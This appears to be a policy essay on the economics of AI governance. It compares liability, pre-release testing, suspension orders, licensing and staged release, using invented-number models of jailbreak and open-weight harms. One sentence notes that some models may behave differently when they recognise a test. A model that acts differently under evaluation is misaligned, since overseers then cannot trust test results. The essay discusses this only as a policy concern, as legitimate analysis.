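In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators know too little about each company to set the right level of care, and companies that might avoid paying for harm they cause have too little reason to take care under liability alone.

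Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion even for companies that can always pay and always get sued. They argue that under a negligence rule, a company pays for an accident only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, and it often can't predict how much care that is.

A 1987 working paper by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, with the same title, gives the mathematics. A company chooses a level of care *x*, which costs C(*x*) and leaves expected harm of A(*x*). Society does best when C(*x*) + A(*x*) is as small as possible. The company instead minimises C(*x*) + A(*x*) × R(*x*), where R(*x*) is the chance that a court finds it negligent. If the legal standard is fairly clear, a little extra care makes a negligence finding very unlikely, so the company takes more care than is best for society. If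 the standard is very unclear, extra care barely changes R, and the company takes too little.

An example with invented numbers shows how a regulator can help.

| | Basic testing | Thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $10 million | $30 million |
| Expected harm | $60 million | $30 million |
| Total cost to society | $70 million | $60 million |
| Chance of a negligence finding | 55% | 50% |
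| Company's expected cost | $43 million | $45 million |
| Chance of a negligence finding, with a legal minimum | 92% | 83% |
| Company's expected cost, with a legal minimum | $65 million | $55 million |

Without a legal minimum, the company chooses basic testing, although thorough testing is better for society. Suppose a regulator sets a minimum slightly below basic testing. The company had thought there was a 40% chance that a court would accept even less than that minimum, and it can now rule that out. The remaining probabilities rise in proportion, so a 55% chance becomes about 92% (55% divided by 60%), and thorough testing becomes the cheaper choice.

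The minimum changes what the company does even though the company was already exceeding it. This is why Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a regulator should set the minimum below the ideal level when liability also applies. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, add a mild assumption needed to complete the argument. However, a minimum makes things worse where the law is already clear and companies are too cautious.

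Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as their example of a technology too new for anyone to know what a court would demand. Frontier AI is in that position now, so their argument supports combining modest testing requirements with lawsuits like California's against OpenAI.

A low minimum standard also depends on courts being free to demand more. American law is split on this. The Supreme Court decided in 2009 that federal approval of a medicine's label doesn't protect its maker from lawsuits under state law, but a year earlier it had protected the makers of medical devices. A law that protected every AI developer who passed a government test would remove the pressure from lawsuits to do more than the test requires.

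Victims' own precautions also matter, since a hospital that installs updates is harder to attack. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that combining liability with safety regulation may be best when victims can affect their risk of harm and compensation covers only part of their loss.

### How a suspension order differs from liability

A suspension order stops further harm, and it works even against an insolvent company, which can still switch off a server. Officials don't have to prove which model caused which loss. But the order doesn't make the company pay for harm already done, so victims get no compensation. Officials also have to judge the danger before they have seen much of the harm, so their knowledge matters more than it does in a lawsuit.

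*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares approval, withdrawal and liability in one model. In the model, evidence about a product builds up first in tests and then in use, and the product leaves the market once the evidence looks bad enough. Liability can lead to withdrawal without a regulator's order, as when lawsuits led to the withdrawal of the drug Bendectin in 1983.

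Under a withdrawal rule, by contrast, a company keeps its full profit until the government orders it to withdraw the product. Henry and colleagues show that this can encourage a company to test for longer before launch, if testing is cheap, because a product with stronger evidence behind it is likely to stay on the market longer. The threat of withdrawal can therefore improve safeguards before release even if the government never carries it out.

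However, their model assumes that the regulator commits in advance to a standard for withdrawal. The order against Fable 5 followed no published standard, so other developers could learn that officials were willing to act but not how much testing would have been enough.

Companies also need to know whether a regulator's decision will last. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study cases in which useful information arrives only after launch but undoing the launch is costly. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reconsider. A regulator has little reason to make that promise for a hosted model released three days ago, but has more reason as hospitals and banks build their systems around the model.

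### A simple model of expected harm

Six quantities are enough to compare testing before release with a shutdown afterwards:

- *p* is the probability that the model has a serious flaw at launch.
- *c* is the share of such flaws that extra testing catches.
- *h* is the harm per day of exposure, beyond what attackers could do with other tools.
- *t* is the number of days until someone detects the flaw and shuts off access.
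- *L* is the harm that a shutdown can't undo, such as the publication of stolen medical records.
- *d* is the daily cost to legitimate users of a delay or shutdown.

A flaw that testing misses does *h* × *t* + *L* of damage. Extra testing for *n* days is worth the delay if:

*p* × *c* × (*h* × *t* + *L*) > *n* × *d*

Repairs also take time, but the company has to make them either before or after launch, so for a hosted model the repair time is roughly the same in both cases.

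When someone reports a possible flaw after release, officials estimate the chance, *q*, that it is serious. A shutdown is worthwhile while the expected daily harm it prevents, *q* × *h*, exceeds the daily loss it causes, *d*. Officials should update *q* whenever new test results arrive.

The three cases below use invented numbers and compare two weeks of extra testing, which costs users $280 million in each case.

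| | Hosted model, narrow flaw | Hosted model, universal jailbreak | Open-weight model, dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| *c* | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| *h* | $0.1 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| *t* | 20 days | 10 days | 120 days |
| *L* | $1 million | $3 billion | Included in *h* |
| *d* | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected benefit of testing | $1.35 million | $300 million | $1.44 billion |
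| Better choice | Release and repair online | Test first; shut down if *q* is above 10% | Test before publishing the weights |

For a hosted model with a narrow flaw, neither a delay nor a shutdown is close to worthwhile, even though the flaw is almost certainly there. This is mainly because *h* is tiny, since other models give the same help. A shutdown would make sense only if the flaw did more than $20 million of extra harm a day, 200 times the figure in the table. In June, Anthropic thought the reported technique belonged in this column of the table, while officials acted as if it belonged in the next one.

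When someone reports a universal jailbreak of a hosted model, the case for a shutdown is strong, because it holds even if officials think there is only an 11% chance that the report is right. It would fail, however, if the developer could block the jailbreak within hours while the model stayed online. The case for two weeks of testing is much weaker. It fails if testers catch 55% of such jailbreaks instead of 60%, or if better monitoring cuts *t* from ten days to five. A developer that is good at noticing misuse can therefore justify a shorter delay.

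When an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, only testing before publication helps, because a shutdown prevents almost nothing once people have copies. There is no simple repair, so a developer that finds such an ability has to withhold the weights. This costs users $20 million a day and prevents $50 million of harm a day until somebody else publishes a similar model. With 120 days until then, testing is clearly worthwhile. If a rival would publish within about 23 days, it isn't, because withholding would help for too short a time. Open weights are therefore the best candidate for a rule before release, but one country's rule may also achieve least here, because developers elsewhere could still publish similar models.

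The model treats *p* and *c* as fixed, so it omits an important effect. How hard companies choose to look for flaws depends on what they expect the government to do with the findings.

### What recent economic models add

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models the choice between acting before release, after it, or both. A company divides its resources between making a product and investigating whether it is harmful, so putting more into the investigation lowers the chance of success. The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market, when it can investigate, ban the product, or allow it and impose a fine.

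In one model, a regulator who acts efficiently after release can remove a company's reason to investigate beforehand. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so a company that discovers harm only exposes itself to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown and imposes the highest fine on those whose harm is known, so the company makes no profit either way. To get companies to investigate, the regulator must accept some decisions that look wrong afterwards, such as lower fines for companies that report harm themselves.

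The result applies mainly to products that are hard to modify, such as asbestos. The developer of a hosted model benefits from finding flaws early because it can easily repair them. The warning still applies if reporting a minor jailbreak could lead to a worldwide suspension, because staff would have a reason to avoid looking closely for flaws.

Competition has a mixed effect in the same model. Companies racing for a market each investigate less, but together they may find more than a monopolist that investigates thoroughly. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that whoever can investigate more cheaply should have the main responsibility. That is probably the developer for jailbreaks, but it is the government when the question is whether a foreign intelligence service is using one.

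Release can also be gradual, as in two other models. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by using a technology more widely from learning by waiting. Wider use provides more evidence but may spread a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast use can grow that changes as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might let 200 organisations use the technology at first, then 2,000 after a month if nothing has gone wrong.

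Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or wants. They assume that expansion is irreversible, which fits open weights much better than hosted models. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that when harms are rare and extreme, people grow steadily more optimistic as long as no disaster occurs. A quiet month can therefore mislead them, since the first clear evidence of harm from AI misuse might be a very large attack.

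In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask who should get a model first, describing a race over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, while the attacker only needs a working exploit. Giving a better model to both sides at once, or to neither, leaves the attacker with the shorter route. Defenders gain when they get the model first, and the best head start is long enough to be useful without delaying wider access too much.

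This is a good argument for programmes like Project Glasswing. Landolt and colleagues mention that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release. Their numerical results are less trustworthy because a panel of language models estimated how much AI helps each side. In the expected-harm model, a head start lowers *h* by the time of the public launch and lowers *d* because some of the most important users already have access.

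Waiting doesn't always help researchers learn how to make models safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing early with pausing later. Knowledge gained during an early pause protects more of the models that follow, but part of it goes out of date as models improve. If 80% of it remains useful after each step up in capability, about half does after three steps. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive, which favours a later pause, but pausing later leaves the earlier risks without that protection.

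### Early warning

Faster warning reduces *t* without delaying anyone's launch. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, which made regulators watch for risks building up across many banks. A jailbreak found at one developer may work on similar models from other developers before they have finished their own reviews.

Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would receive reports of dangerous abilities, stolen models and similar problems, then send each one to a group of specialists with a prepared plan. Companies would also have to tighten their controls as risk grew. One of the measures counts the hours experts spent attacking a model, adjusted for their independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative numbers, 100 hours by a fully independent tester would count as 20 if the tester could only send requests to the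 model, and as 100 if the tester had access to its weights.

The proposal covers only models that developers use internally and would start as a voluntary pilot. It would have been more useful for the Hugging Face break-in than for Fable 5. But a clearinghouse can only pass on what companies report, so it has the same incentive problem that Figueroa and colleagues describe.

### What medicines and aircraft can teach

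Medicines are the usual example of strict approval. American regulators kept thalidomide off the market, which Figueroa and colleagues cite as a case where precaution averted severe harm. Such caution takes time, and Henry and colleagues give an average of twelve years from a drug's first laboratory testing to its approval.

Aviation relies more on action after release. The US regulator authorised the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests, and much of the industry's certification work is delegated to manufacturers. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two fatal crashes. Henry and colleagues point out that the threat of lawsuits and large damages plays a bigger part in aviation than it does for medicines.

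On one account, the choice between approval and liability depends on how much of a product's benefit goes to people other than its maker. When that share is large, as with an important drug, liability discourages valuable experiments, and approval with fairly lenient standards works better. By this reasoning, AI that helps thousands of defenders repair software should face a lenient approval process rather than heavy damages.

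The comparison with AI fails in several ways, and not all of them favour the same side. A drug trial measures how a fixed substance affects patients who aren't trying to make it fail. Attackers search for prompts that make an AI model fail, so a low failure rate in tests is a much weaker guide to later use. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which an aircraft can't do. And AI developers replace their products every few months, so a twelve-year trial would make no sense.

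Recall is easier for a hosted model than for medicines or aircraft, because there are no physical products to track down. It is harder for open weights, because downloaded copies, unlike pills, don't get used up. Suspending a model may also protect people less than grounding a type of aircraft, because attackers can switch to other models that may be just as useful to them, while passengers switch to aircraft that don't share the defect.

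### The main positions and the best replies

One argument for giving developers the main responsibility, with outside auditors checking them, is that developers find and fix flaws fastest. In one version, which Mehta attributes to Hadfield and Clark, the government would license private regulators that compete to oversee AI companies. It would set the required results and audit the regulators. An obvious objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. The government's audits are meant to prevent this, but they work only if officials can recognise a bad result, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to save them from building.

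Supporters of a statutory power to block models want officials to have clear authority and a fair procedure. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that the existing AI institutes lack this power and that lawsuits come too late to fill the gap. It recommends a specialised agency with a preventive mission like that of the US drug regulator. A blocking power suits hosted models, because officials who act within days of release can still prevent most of the harm. It comes too late for published weights, so developers would also have to be required to notify the government before publishing them. An administration could also use the power against a company it dislikes, but time limits and published evidence would reduce that risk.

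Licensing goes further by requiring approval before release. Mark and Scher observe that governments tend to act after a catastrophe, as when the United States created its aviation regulator following a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that with advanced AI there may be no chance to recover and learn. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a country could introduce licensing gradually. Companies would first share their own test results, then independent institutes would run the tests, and eventually a regulator would decide whether to authorise release. Governments could enforce this by limiting access to advanced chips.

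A lighter option would require approval only for the most sensitive uses. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to require certification before AI agents do high-risk work, particularly for governments. Other uses might need only disclosure or public tests. Liability would apply after any unlawful act.

The strongest objection to licensing is that regulators have their own incentives to limit or delay approval. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, shows that a regulator who expects others to judge the decision later will do this even when no new information is coming. People blame officials when an approved model makes an attack possible, but rarely notice the flaws that defenders would have repaired with a rejected model. Another objection is that a licence requirement binds only the country that imposes it. *From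 Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict British rules might deny people the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much. Both objections are weaker if licensing covers only abilities that no public model yet has, because a delay then denies attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere.

Intervening only after harm occurs lets governments act on real evidence and spares companies whose products turn out to be safe. Papers in other fields defend this approach, including *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), which also considers mandatory liability insurance. Insurance could answer the objection that a developer can't pay for a disaster. In Shavell's account, if insurers can see how careful a company is, they charge careful companies less, so companies still have a reason to take care. If insurers can't see this, full cover makes a company less careful. An insurer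 of frontier models would therefore need, before release, the kind of access that METR's staff have at Anthropic.
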